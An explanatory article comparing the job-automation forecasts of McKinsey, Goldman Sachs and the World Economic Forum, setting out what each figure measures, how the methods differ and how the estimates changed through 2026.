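# Forecasts of job automation by McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and the World Economic Forum

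## What the forecasts count and who makes them

Forecasts of job automation estimate how much paid work machines and software could take over, or will have taken over by some date, and how that affects the number of jobs. The press and policy papers cite three of them most often. In 2017 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that automation could displace 400 to 800 million workers worldwide by 2030. In 2023 the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. In the newest of the three, the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), employers expect the world to gain 217 million jobs and lose 128 million by 2032, a net gain of 89 million.

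These figures measure different things, so they can't be added together or ranked as they stand. McKinsey's range is the number of people who lose their present work, before any new work is counted. Goldman Sachs's figure is the work AI could do across many jobs, converted into full-time jobs, whether or not employers ever hand those tasks over. The World Economic Forum subtracts job losses from gains, and its total includes the effects of population growth, trade conflict and the energy transition as well as technology. The figures can also overlap, since the same payroll clerk's work could be included in all three.

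### The three publishers

McKinsey sells management advice to companies, governments and charities. Its partners own the firm, according to its *2025 Sustainable and inclusive growth disclosure report*, and its job forecasts come from an in-house research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute. *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (Manyika, Lund and colleagues, 2017), the report behind the 400 to 800 million estimate, states that the partners also pay for the institute's research and that no business or government commissions it. This keeps out sponsors who want a particular answer, but the institute is still close to McKinsey's own business. Its directors are senior partners, and the biographies on McKinsey's *Our People* page show that several of them also advise banks, health care institutions and other clients. A firm that advises on automation does better when its clients expect a great deal of it.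 Governments read the institute's work too, and California's Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight agency, keeps the 2017 report on its website as written testimony.

Goldman Sachs earns its money by advising on mergers, selling new shares and bonds for companies, trading, and managing investments. This revenue pays the salaries of its economists, who write mainly for the bank's clients, such as pension funds and asset managers, though newspapers soon report their larger numbers. These clients mostly want to know how AI will affect growth and profits. The bank benefits when people expect large economic change, because that encourages companies to raise capital and investors to trade, and the bank takes fees on both.

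The World Economic Forum is a Swiss non-profit foundation, best known for its yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. Member and partner companies fund most of its work through fees. Its Centre for the New Economy and Society publishes the jobs report roughly every two years, and for the latest edition the Forum surveyed more than 1,500 employers with over 24 million workers. Large companies therefore fund the Forum, supply its data and make up a good part of its readership, alongside ministries and training bodies. Companies also have some reason to describe their own staffing plans favourably. The Forum also publishes articles by another of the forecasters, listed on the *McKinsey Global Institute* page of its website.

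None of the three organizations gains much from finding that little will change, though their stake in the subject does not make their forecasts wrong.

### From tasks to job totals

Most forecasts of automation begin by dividing occupations into tasks. For the United States, the usual source is O\*NET, the government's database of the tasks, activities and skills in each occupation. It covers almost 1,000 occupations, and workers in each of them supply much of the information, as Coelli and Borland (2019) explain in *Behind the headline number*. O\*NET was not designed to measure automation, so forecasters have to judge for themselves which of its entries a machine could handle.

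That judgement gives a job's exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could perform. An exposed job won't necessarily disappear. A related measure, technical automation potential, is the share of working time that existing technology could take over if cost, law and custom were no obstacle. The two measures can differ considerably for the same worker. If a clerk has ten tasks and software could do five of them, the clerk's exposure is 50%. If those five tasks take up only one day of a five-day week, the technical automation potential is 20%.

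Both measures go out of date. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford study that started the modern run of estimates, Frey and Osborne noted that chat programs had so far failed to convince judges that they were human. They thought computers were unlikely to take over work demanding creative or social intelligence within the next decade or two. Language models can now write, converse and program, so any estimate of technical potential made before them needs redoing.

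Adoption, unlike potential, is the extent to which employers actually use automation by a given date. It depends on wages, the price of machines, regulation and resistance. Frey and Osborne give two examples in which the technology was hardly the obstacle. In the eighteenth century, only Britain at first mechanised cotton production, because British wages were high relative to the cost of capital. In 2011, the British government scrapped a £12.7 billion system of electronic patient records after doctors resisted it.

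Adoption leads to displacement, which is the loss of existing work to automation, before counting any new work. A worker whose job is automated counts as displaced even if they find another job the following month. Net job change is the number of jobs created minus the number displaced over a period. Since many people work part-time, forecasters often express these figures in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the work of one full-time worker, so two half-time workers make one FTE.

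An invented example shows how much these measures differ. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 full-time workers who each work 40 hours a week, for a total of 40,000 hours. Existing technology could do 40% of those hours, which is 16,000 hours or 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs). By the target year, employers have automated a quarter of that, which is 4,000 hours or 100 FTEs. If every 40 automated hours displace one full-time job, automation has displaced 100 jobs. Over the same years, 60 new full-time jobs appear, so the net loss is 40.

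| Number | What it counts | A truthful headline |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Workers with at least some automatable tasks | "AI exposes 1,000 jobs to automation" |
| 400 | Working time that technology could take over, in FTEs | "Machines could do the work of 400 people" |
| 100 | Existing work lost by the target year, in FTEs | "Automation to displace 100 workers" |
| 40 | Displaced jobs minus new jobs | "Occupation to shrink by 40 jobs" |

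The largest of these figures is 25 times the smallest, and an editor could print any of them without a lie.

The main problem is the assumption that automated hours translate "one for one" into lost jobs. If the 4,000 automated hours are spread evenly across the 1,000 workers, each gets back four hours a week and no job disappears. The employer can dismiss 100 people, shorten the week, or sell more. Each unit of output now takes only 90% of the human hours it took before, so sales would have to rise by about 11% to keep all 1,000 workers busy. Whether they rise depends on how customers respond to lower prices, which a database of tasks doesn't cover.

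The net figure can also be misleading. If 120 new jobs had appeared instead of 60, the occupation would have grown by 20, but the existing work of 100 people would still have disappeared. The new jobs may be in another city or require skills that the displaced workers lack.

### The dispute over 47% and 9%

Economists argued at length about these distinctions before most of the famous numbers came out. The argument began when Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, put 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Coelli and Borland counted more than 4,100 academic citations of the study by August 2019. Other researchers applied its probabilities to Germany, Japan, South Africa and dozens of developing countries.

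Frey and Osborne derived the 47% from judgments about 70 occupations. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the O\*NET description of each occupation and labelled it 1 if they judged that computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They picked the occupations they felt most sure about. They then chose nine O\*NET ratings to represent what they saw as the remaining obstacles to automation: perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, for instance), creative intelligence (originality) and social intelligence (persuasion). Finally, they trained a statistical classifier to predict the labels from the nine ratings and applied it to all 702 occupations in the data.

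For each occupation, the classifier produces a score, *f*, and converts it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). A score of zero means even odds. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was 0.7 or more, which corresponds to a score of about 0.85, and counted all of its workers as high-risk. That gave 47% of employment at high risk, 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

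To check the classifier, they trained it on half of the 70 labels and had it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. This is a respectable result, but it shows only that the group labelled consistently, and the group could still be wrong about what machines can do.

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected to classifying whole occupations as either automatable or not, because people with the same job title do different work. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks in a US survey did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the probability was 92%, and only 4% worked without either.

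Arntz and colleagues reused the Oxford probabilities instead of asking a new panel of experts. They attached them to individual American workers in PIAAC, a survey in which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks adults about their skills and the tasks they do at work. PIAAC records occupations only in broad groups, so each worker at first got several candidate probabilities. The team estimated how the probabilities varied with workers' tasks and other characteristics, gave more weight to the candidates that fitted best, and repeated the two steps until the weights settled. They then used the finished model to estimate a single probability for each worker. With the same 70% cut-off, 9% of workers in the United States counted as high-risk. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9%, with a range from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

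Much of the fall comes from the 70% cut-off. When everyone in an occupation shares one probability, a rating of 98% puts all bookkeeping clerks in the high-risk group. When the probabilities depend on each person's tasks, a clerk who spends half the week with clients may drop to 60% and leave the group, though software could still do much of that clerk's work. Values that used to bunch near 0 and 100% move toward the middle, and few stay above 70%. The 9% is therefore the share of workers above the cut-off, not the share of work that machines could do.

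It is less clear how much of the gap the unit of analysis explains by itself. In a later paper, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) held everything else fixed and found that allowing for different tasks within occupations cut the US share at high risk from 38% to 9%. In *The future of employment revisited*, Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023) found a smaller effect in Austria. They asked 35 experts about common Austrian occupations and used the answers to build two kinds of model, both based on individual workers' tasks. A yes-or-no model, built only on occupations where at least three-quarters of the experts agreed, put 45% of workers at high risk. A model built on the experts' average answers put 12% at high risk, or 20% when every worker in an occupation was given the same typical tasks. Switching from occupations to individual jobs therefore lowered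 the Austrian share by eight percentage points, while switching from the yes-or-no model to the averaging model lowered it by 33. The averaging model also predicted held-out data somewhat better, which Lorenz and colleagues take as a reason to find the lower shares more plausible.

Other estimates have stayed near the low end. In *Automation, skills use and training*, written for the OECD, Nedelkoska and Quintini used finer occupational categories. They estimated that about 14% of jobs in 32 countries, or more than 66 million workers, were at risk of automation, according to the summary in IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018).

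The OECD figures still rely on the Oxford labels, which Coelli and Borland found questionable. The Oxford group had marked 37 of the 70 occupations as fully automatable, including accountants and auditors, whose O\*NET tasks include interviewing staff and advising on financial systems. Coelli and Borland argued partly that AI could not interpret information, which now looks wrong. They also objected, more convincingly, that the question put to the experts assumed the necessary data would be available, when gathering information is a large part of what many of these professionals do.

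Both teams estimated the risk of automation, not the number of jobs that would be lost. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", although elsewhere in the paper they said computers would likely replace high-probability occupations "relatively soon". Arntz and colleagues gave three reasons not to equate jobs at risk with job losses: employers adopt new technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks when it arrives, and it creates jobs through new demand and greater competitiveness.

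Coelli and Borland tested whether the Oxford probabilities helped to explain which US occupations grew or shrank between 2013 and 2018. The probabilities did not help once the comparison accounted for an older, simpler classification of jobs as routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive. The test covered only five years, whereas the Oxford claim was about a decade or two, and it ended before generative AI reached most offices.

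## McKinsey's estimates from 2017 to 2026

Frey and Osborne and their critics argued about which jobs were at risk. In *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, Manyika and colleagues also estimated how many workers automation would displace by 2030. The estimate depended on how fast employers would adopt automation and how many jobs would be lost as a result. McKinsey has since predicted earlier adoption, and in 2026 it dropped the assumption it had used to convert automated hours into lost jobs.

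### From activities to 800 million workers

Manyika and colleagues split about 800 occupations into more than 2,000 activities. They rated the activities on 18 capabilities, such as sensory perception, fine motor skills and natural language understanding. Technology can take over an activity once it performs well enough on each capability the activity needs. Answering a shopper's question about a product, for example, requires a good command of language but hardly any dexterity.

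Technical potential doesn't show when automation will happen, so the team also modelled the delays before employers use a technology. Engineers need time to turn a laboratory result into a product. The product then has to cost less than the wages it saves, which happens later in poor countries than in rich ones. Even then, adoption takes years. The model estimated the share of current working hours that automation would take over by 2030 in 46 countries. The team multiplied this share by the expected 2030 labour force to estimate the number of workers displaced.

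| Scenario for 2030 | Share of hours automated | Workers displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest | 0% | 10 million |
| Midpoint | 15% | 400 million |
| Fastest | 30% | 800 million |

Dividing 400 million by 15% gives a labour force of about 2.7 billion, and so does dividing 800 million by 30%. The 10 million in the slowest scenario are about 0.4% of that, which rounds to zero. (An exhibit in the technical appendix prints the share as "1 – weighted automation potential". That would be the work left to people, and it doesn't reproduce the totals.)

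The commonly quoted range of 400 to 800 million displaced workers covers only the middle and fastest scenarios. The slowest scenario displaces 10 million, so readers who see only the quoted range may mistake 400 million for the cautious estimate. Manyika and colleagues wrote that their intent was "not to forecast", and they gave the scenarios no probabilities.

### From automated hours to lost jobs

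The total depends on two assumptions. The first is that jobs fall in proportion to the hours automated, so automating 15% of an occupation's hours eliminates 15% of its jobs. If employers instead turned only half of the saved hours into job cuts and used the rest to produce more, the range would be 200 to 400 million, with the same technology and speed of adoption.

Some cases in McKinsey's later work fit the assumption badly. McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* (November 2025) reports that the number of US radiologists grew by about 3% a year between 2017 and 2024, while AI became much better at reading scans. The Mayo Clinic has enlarged its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 and uses hundreds of AI models. Radiology is a favourable example because an ageing population needs more scans, but it shows that demand can grow faster than automation reduces the need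 for workers.

The same report also describes a utility company that receives more than seven million support calls a year. Its old phone system resolved about 10% of them and left the other 90% to staff. AI agents now take roughly 40% of the calls and resolve more than 80% of those by themselves, which leaves staff with at most about 68% of all calls. That is about a quarter fewer than before, so on the 2017 assumption a quarter of the jobs should go. However, the remaining calls are harder and may take longer. On the other hand, the average cost per call fell by about half, which suggests a saving of more than a quarter. McKinsey doesn't report how headcount changed, and it would be hard to guess from the share of calls automated.

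The second assumption is that the mix of occupations stays fixed until 2030. In an invented economy, half of the workers are clerks, with 30% of their hours automated, and half are carers, with 10%, so the average is 20%. If by the target year only 30% of workers are clerks and 70% are carers, the average falls to 16%, and the estimate of displaced workers falls by a fifth. If workers instead move into occupations that are easier to automate, an estimate based on a fixed mix will be too low. The assumption is likely to matter most in countries such as India and China, where millions of people have been leaving farm work for factories and services.

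### The new jobs in the 2017 report

Manyika and colleagues also estimated that seven sources of labour demand could together create 555 to 890 million jobs by 2030: rising incomes, care for ageing populations, the development and use of technology, infrastructure, buildings, the energy transition, and paid services that replace unpaid housework. The total includes a "step-up" scenario, in which governments and companies deliberately spend more on things like infrastructure and housing.

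On these figures, the world would have a net loss of 245 million jobs with the fastest automation and the least job creation, and a net gain of 490 million with midpoint automation and the most job creation. A small net gain would not be enough to employ everyone, because some of the new jobs must go to people who join the labour force before 2030.

Most displaced workers in the model find a new job in the same broad category of occupations. At the midpoint, 75 million workers (about 3% of the labour force) have to change category, and in the fastest scenario 375 million (about 14%) do. These figures are more useful for retraining policy than the totals of 400 and 800 million displaced workers, but newspapers have quoted them much less.

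### How generative AI moved the dates

McKinsey had to redo its ratings of what technology could do soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023, experts brought forward the dates when they expected technology to reach a wide range of capabilities. The report highlights natural-language understanding. McKinsey had earlier estimated that technology might match the median person at this in 2027 at the earliest, but the new analysis moved that date to 2023.

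That rating affects a large part of the economy, because activities that require an understanding of language take up a quarter of all working time. Mainly for this reason, McKinsey raised its estimate of technical automation potential from about half of working time to 60–70%. McKinsey's accompanying chart, *Automatic for the people*, breaks the change down by type of work.

| Type of work | Potential without generative AI | Potential with generative AI |
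|---|---|---|
| Applying expertise | 24.5% | 58.5% |
| Managing | 15.5% | 49.0% |
| Dealing with stakeholders | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| Processing data | 73.0% | 90.5% |
| Collecting data | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| Unpredictable physical work | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| Predictable physical work | 72.5% | 73.0% |

McKinsey's estimate of the potential for automating management roughly tripled, while its estimate for physical work hardly changed. Its earlier models had projected that automation would most affect people with lower-middle incomes, but in the 2023 results the most affected were well-paid, well-educated workers, such as university literature teachers, who prepare tests and mark essays.

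McKinsey also moved its adoption dates earlier. Its older scenarios had half of the time spent on 2016 work activities automated between 2035 and 2070, with a midpoint around 2053. Its new scenarios have half of the time spent on 2023 activities automated between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. McKinsey calls this an acceleration of "roughly a decade", but the midpoint moved by eight years, the early date by five and the late date by ten. Because six years had also passed, the midpoint was 22 years away instead of 36.

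In McKinsey's 2023 midpoint scenario, about a quarter to a third of work activities could change within ten years. If "change" here means automation, this is close to the fastest scenario of 2017, in which 30% of hours would be automated by 2030. McKinsey used its 2023 estimates to forecast that automation of all kinds could raise productivity by 0.5 to 3.4% a year until 2040. The forecast assumes that workers move to other activities in which they are at least as productive as they were in 2022, an assumption that people worried about automation doubt.

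### The American estimates of 2025 and 2026

In *Agents, robots, and us*, the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US working hours, with software agents doing 44% and robots 13%. This is lower than the 60–70% estimated in 2023, despite two years of rapid progress in AI. The difference doesn't show that technical potential fell, because the figures reflect different scenarios. According to a chart note in the report's European edition, the chart uses the late scenario of the experts' estimates, while the early scenario for the world is 60–70%.

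The 57% includes technology that had worked only in a laboratory, and McKinsey Global Institute warns that the figure is not a forecast of job losses. It is far less certain how much of this technology employers will use soon. The institute also scored about 6,800 skills on their exposure to automation by 2030. The median skill scored about 28 in the midpoint adoption scenario and 51 in the early one. The institute did not address whether new industries would absorb displaced workers, which it called "a question beyond the scope of this research".

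Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion* that, in their base case, automation reduces US demand for labour by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs over the next decade, while growth creates demand for more than 40 million. Gioino (2026), in *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*, puts the new demand at about 41 million jobs, so the net gain by 2035 is around five million. The new demand comes from health care and rising living standards, from building infrastructure and data centres, and from kinds of work that don't exist yet. The last source is the hardest to check, since Ramírez and colleagues describe these as jobs "we cannot yet imagine".

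About 11 million workers, or 7% of employees, would have to change occupation, with a range of 6 to 16 million. This is much lower than 36 million because most of the shift takes place within occupations. If automation removes paperwork equal to 100,000 nursing jobs while an older population needs 150,000 more nurses, the 100,000 jobs count toward the 36 million, but no nurse has to leave nursing.

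These 11 million are mostly low-paid workers, not the managers and experts one might expect from the 2023 report. Ramírez and colleagues found that more than 70% of the declining employment is in the bottom two-fifths of the wage scale, mainly in office support, retail and transport. According to Gioino, low-paid workers are 7.6 times as likely as well-paid ones to have to change occupation. These findings are compatible with the 2023 report, because generative AI can change a manager's tasks a great deal while demand for managers grows and demand for clerks shrinks.

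Changing occupation would be difficult for many of them. Only one worker in seven could move directly into a growing job with little retraining and no loss of pay, and about 85% of growing jobs require a credential. *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces* (Catlin, 2026) gives the example of an administrative assistant who wants to become a project manager. The assistant already does tasks that make up about 58% of a project manager's work, but many employers ask for a degree and a professional certificate. The law requires a credential for 38% of growing jobs. For another 47%, only employers require it, and they could drop the requirement.

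An average of 770,000 workers a year would have to move to a different occupational group, 3.6 times the historical rate. Gioino reports that about 788,000 a year did so between 2019 and 2022, and that McKinsey saw no lasting damage. This is somewhat reassuring, but employers were unusually short of staff for part of that period, and the projected moves would have to continue for a decade.

Gioino also notes that the 11 million figure is close to the 12 million career changes McKinsey forecast in 2023. The newer forecast runs to 2035 rather than 2030, so it implies fewer changes a year.

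### Half of working hours by 2035 or by 2045

In an October 2026 Fortune article about McKinsey's new report, Estrada (2026) wrote that AI could automate more than half of US working hours over the next decade. This estimate isn't comparable with the 2045 midpoint from 2023, so the two don't show another ten-year acceleration.

"Could automate" may refer to technical potential or to adoption. It probably means adoption, because McKinsey had already put today's technical potential at 57% of US hours, and it would be strange to give "more than half" as the potential for 2035. Still, Estrada writes that 80% of office-support hours are "potentially" automated by 2035, which leaves some doubt.

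Even if both figures describe adoption, the 2045 midpoint is for the world and the 2035 figure is for the United States. McKinsey expected automation to come sooner in rich countries, because machines pay for themselves faster where wages are high, and later in China, India and Mexico. The United States should therefore reach the halfway mark before the world does, even if the forecast has not changed. A date of 2035 also falls within the global range of 2030 to 2060. Measuring an acceleration would require comparing the new US figure with the US curve from the 2023 model.

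If the 2035 figure does describe adoption, McKinsey has moved far from its old way of counting jobs. The US workforce is about 161 million full-time equivalents. Automating half of their hours would remove some 80 million jobs under the proportional assumption, but Ramírez and colleagues estimate a reduction of 36 million. They state that automation reduces labour demand "not on a one-for-one basis".

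The change of method also makes McKinsey's US totals hard to compare over time. In 2017, Manyika and colleagues estimated that automation would displace 39 million American workers by 2030 at the midpoint and 73 million in the fastest scenario. The newer estimate is lower, at 36 million by 2035, although AI has advanced much faster than McKinsey expected. The new model converts each automated hour into fewer lost jobs, so the lower total doesn't show that McKinsey now expects less automation. Applying the same conversion to the 2017 scenarios would also reduce the global estimate of 400 to 800 million.

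### Checking the 2017 scenarios

World employment has grown over the part of the 2017 scenarios' period that has passed, which is most of it. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that compiles world employment statistics, estimates that about 3.3 billion people had work in 2017 and that about 3.6 billion have it now. This growth is far from the loss of 800 million jobs that some readers may have understood the 2017 report to predict.

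The ILO total cannot show which scenario is right, however, because it is a net figure. A rise of 300 million could result from 10 million displaced workers and 310 million new jobs, or from 400 million displaced workers and 700 million new jobs. The ILO total also covers the whole world, whereas the scenarios cover 46 countries.

Data on single occupations are somewhat more informative. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of bank tellers fell from about 500,000 in 2016 to about 350,000 in 2023. Online banking is an obvious cause, though banks also merged and closed branches. If automation accounts for most of the fall, the slowest scenario is hard to believe, because one small occupation in one country would already account for more than 1% of the 10 million job losses projected worldwide.

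Over the same years, the number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million to about 2 million. The McKinsey Global Institute counts drivers among the workers whose jobs machines could in theory take over almost completely, so high technical potential has not yet led to fewer jobs in trucking. But the driver count, like the world total, is a net figure, and software may have taken over some of the industry's work while freight grew.

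Measuring displacement directly would mean following individual jobs and recording why each one ended. Official US statistics count layoffs but do not record whether a machine took over the work, and counts of layoffs that employers attribute to AI depend on what employers choose to announce. Neither source counts a job that disappears when a clerk retires and the employer uses new software instead of hiring a replacement.

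## Goldman Sachs' 300 million exposed jobs and its later estimates

McKinsey's totals depend on a model of how fast employers adopt automation. Goldman Sachs's estimate of 300 million exposed jobs has no such model and no target year, because it counts only work that AI could do. Since 2025 the bank's economists have also estimated how many workers AI will displace, but they use a different method, so these figures don't update the 300 million.

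### From 13 activities to 300 million jobs

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) published the estimate in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They used the O\*NET database's descriptions of more than 900 US occupations. They judged 13 of the 39 work activities they took from it to be exposed to AI, including getting information, scheduling and administrative work.

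O\*NET rates the difficulty of these activities on a seven-point scale, and Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI could handle anything up to level 4. For scheduling, level 2 is making appointments for patients from a fixed timetable, level 4 is preparing the work schedule for sales clerks in a large shop, and level 6 is planning a complex conference with parallel sessions.

For each occupation, they calculated the share of the workload that AI could do, giving more weight to important and complex tasks. Suppose a job has four activities of equal weight, and two are on the list of 13, one at level 3 and the other at level 5. AI can do only the level 3 activity, so the job's exposure is 25%. They treated occupations with a lot of physical or outdoor work as impossible to automate, however much paperwork those occupations involve.

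The average across the US workforce was also 25%. It was 46% for office support, 44% for law, 32% for management and 6% for construction. About two-thirds of occupations had some exposure, and in most of those AI could take over between a quarter and a half of the workload. The same method gave 24% for the euro area and 18% for the world.

The 18% is hard to reconcile with the 300 million, because 300 million is 18% of about 1.7 billion, roughly half of the world's workers. Hatzius and colleagues don't state which workers they counted. Their assumption that AI would not affect farming in emerging economies can't explain the gap, since farming employs about a quarter of the world's workers and 18% of the rest would still be more than 450 million. The 300 million may cover only the countries that Goldman's economists follow, as the note's estimate of the effect on world GDP does. Converting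 part-time work into full-time jobs would lower the figure a little further.

### Which jobs count as replaced

Hatzius and colleagues then sorted jobs by how exposed they were, a step that headlines about the 300 million usually left out. They assumed "for illustration" that AI would probably replace a job if it could do at least half of the tasks. Jobs with 10–49% exposure would keep their workers, with AI as a complement, and jobs below 10% would hardly change. On these assumptions AI would replace 7% of US employment, complement 63% and leave 30% unaffected.

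Under McKinsey's old proportional rule, full adoption of AI at 25% exposure would have eliminated 25% of jobs. With the 50% threshold, the same exposure eliminates 7%, or about 11 million American jobs. Hatzius and colleagues offer no evidence for setting the threshold at 50%, and it can understate or overstate job losses. If AI takes over 40% of the work in an office of ten people, the employer could manage with six, yet no job would count as replaced. An office with 60% exposure could keep all ten people if cheaper work brought in enough new customers.

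Hatzius and colleagues called their 25% estimate conservative, partly because other published estimates were higher. Their chart labels all of those estimates as the share of full-time equivalent employment exposed to AI, although they measure different things. It includes Frey and Osborne's 47%, which is the share of workers in high-risk occupations, and McKinsey's 23% from 2017, which is a scenario for adoption.

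### Moving the difficulty ceiling

To test the assumption about difficulty, Hatzius and colleagues repeated the calculation for weaker and stronger AI. The productivity column shows how much AI would add to annual US growth in output per hour over ten years.

| Scenario | Share of US work exposed | Added productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Much weaker AI (level 2) | 14% | 0.3 points |
| Slightly weaker AI | 20% | 0.8 points |
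| Baseline (level 4) | 25% | 1.5 points |
| Slightly stronger AI | 26% | 2.4 points |
| Much stronger AI (level 6) | 27% | 2.9 points |
| AI combined with robots | 35% | not given |

Raising the ceiling above level 4 makes very little difference to exposure, because most of the remaining work is physical or belongs to the 26 activities that Hatzius and colleagues excluded from the start. The productivity gain still nearly doubles, probably because more jobs cross the 50% line and, in the model, their workers move into other employment.

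AI systems in late 2026 are well past level 4 and can do much of what the 2023 note placed at level 6, such as studying international tax law or compiling data for a complex scientific report. Jason Furman, who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that a team of about ten people with AI could handle much of the council's analytical work, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Raising the ceiling to match these abilities would move Goldman's estimate only from 25% to 27%.

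The list of 13 activities has held up less well than the ceiling. It leaves out creative thinking, problem-solving and work with computers, which helps explain why computer and mathematical jobs scored only 29%, slightly below sales. Two years later, the bank's economists named computer programmers among the workers most at risk. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects far more from AI than any of Goldman's scenarios. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 puts the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

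### How 6–7% became 9%

In August 2025 Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong estimated that AI could displace 6–7% of US workers if employers adopted it widely, with a range of 3–14% under other assumptions. Their estimate was 2.5% if today's uses of AI spread across the economy and jobs fell in proportion to the time saved. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) summarises their work.

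Briggs and Dong switched from counting the jobs above a threshold to estimating job losses from productivity gains. They assumed that AI would raise labour productivity by 15% once employers had fully adopted it, and applied "the historical relationship between technologically driven productivity gains and job loss" (their January note, quoted in Fortune, 2026). The result is very close to the 7% of 2023 but doesn't independently confirm it. The 2023 note forecast 1.5 points of extra productivity growth a year for ten years, or about 15% in total, and the 7% of displaced workers was one of the inputs to that forecast.

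The effect on unemployment is much smaller than 6–7%. In the past, each percentage point of technology-driven productivity growth has raised the unemployment rate by 0.3 points, and the effect has faded within two years. A 15% gain spread over ten years is about 1.5 points a year, which would raise unemployment by just under half a point, matching the rise Goldman Sachs reports. If employers adopt AI quickly, more people will be looking for work at the same time.

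By June 2026, Briggs had raised the estimate to about 9% of workers, or 15 million people over ten years. He still assumed a 15% productivity gain. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) attributes the increase to a change in what he counted. He had previously counted the workers who were unemployed at a given time, but now he counted everyone who lost a job over the whole period. If 100 people lose their jobs every month and each needs three months to find another, 300 are unemployed at any time, but 1,200 have lost a job by the end of the year. The rise to 9% therefore doesn't mean that Goldman has become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs since 2025.

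The new method assumes that each 1% gain in productivity raises the rate of job destruction by 0.5 to 0.6% over the following two years. For a 15% gain, the higher figure gives 9% and the lower gives 7.5%, or about 12 million people. The estimate therefore changes by three million workers depending on which end of this rounded range is used.

Briggs expects the economy to absorb these workers. On Goldman Sachs' *Exchanges* podcast in June, he said that the United States creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million, so a 5% rise in job creation would be enough. That rise would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million in ten years. He also pointed out that technology had created the positions behind about 85% of job growth over the past 80 years. But the 2023 note, which Briggs co-wrote, included a finding by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that since the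 1980s, technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new roles for them.

Briggs's October 2026 note is mostly about timing. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Briggs estimated AI would displace up to 9% of workers and slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3%. Many of the displaced workers will find new jobs, so the two percentages don't mean that 12% of people will be out of work.

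Briggs expects most of the disruption to come in recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, then fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 without recovering. Across 25 occupations that earlier technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. This makes the forecast difficult to test while the economy is growing, since he would expect few layoffs until the next downturn.

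### Acemoglu's objection

Acemoglu, who teaches at MIT, doubts that employers will find it profitable to automate most of what AI can do. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he started from an estimate that AI could do about 20% of the work in the US economy. He multiplied this by 23%, the share of exposed work for which research on computer vision had found automation cheaper than human labour. That left 4.6% of work for AI to take over within ten years. He concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over the decade. Goldman's 15% is for labour productivity and has no fixed end date, but these differences can't explain such a wide gap.

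Briggs replied in a Goldman publication the same year. He agreed that many exposed tasks were too expensive to automate at the time, but expected costs to fall, as they usually do with new technology. He also objected that Acemoglu had left out the new tasks that AI would create and the output of displaced workers in their next jobs.

Briggs seems to have the better argument about the price of AI itself, because a vision system often needs its own cameras and training data for each task, while one language model can serve thousands of tasks. But price is not the only obstacle to automation. Neil Thompson, whose MIT laboratory produced the computer vision research, said on the podcast that AI also needs access to the right information, such as medical records that privacy rules protect. Acemoglu argued on the same podcast that large employers still lack reliable, easy-to-use applications,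 except in programming, where the users are experts who can check the output.

Acemoglu now expects net job losses of "less than two to four percent" within five years, and larger ones over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing mainly in replacing workers. His figure is lower than Goldman's 9% but more pessimistic in one respect, because it is a net loss. Goldman's 9% counts displaced workers, and Briggs expects new jobs for all of them in the long run. Acemoglu sees no economic law that makes job creation keep up with job destruction.

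### Layoffs so far

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Dong and Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Displacing 15 million workers in ten years would take an average of 125,000 a month.

Goldman's own model put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. The model estimates the net effect on employment in the affected industries, so it reflects slower hiring as well as layoffs. Announced layoffs vary widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, found that employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 and for 1,265 in October. AI's usefulness did not change enough in five months to explain that drop, so the monthly numbers are a poor guide to the technology's effect on jobs.

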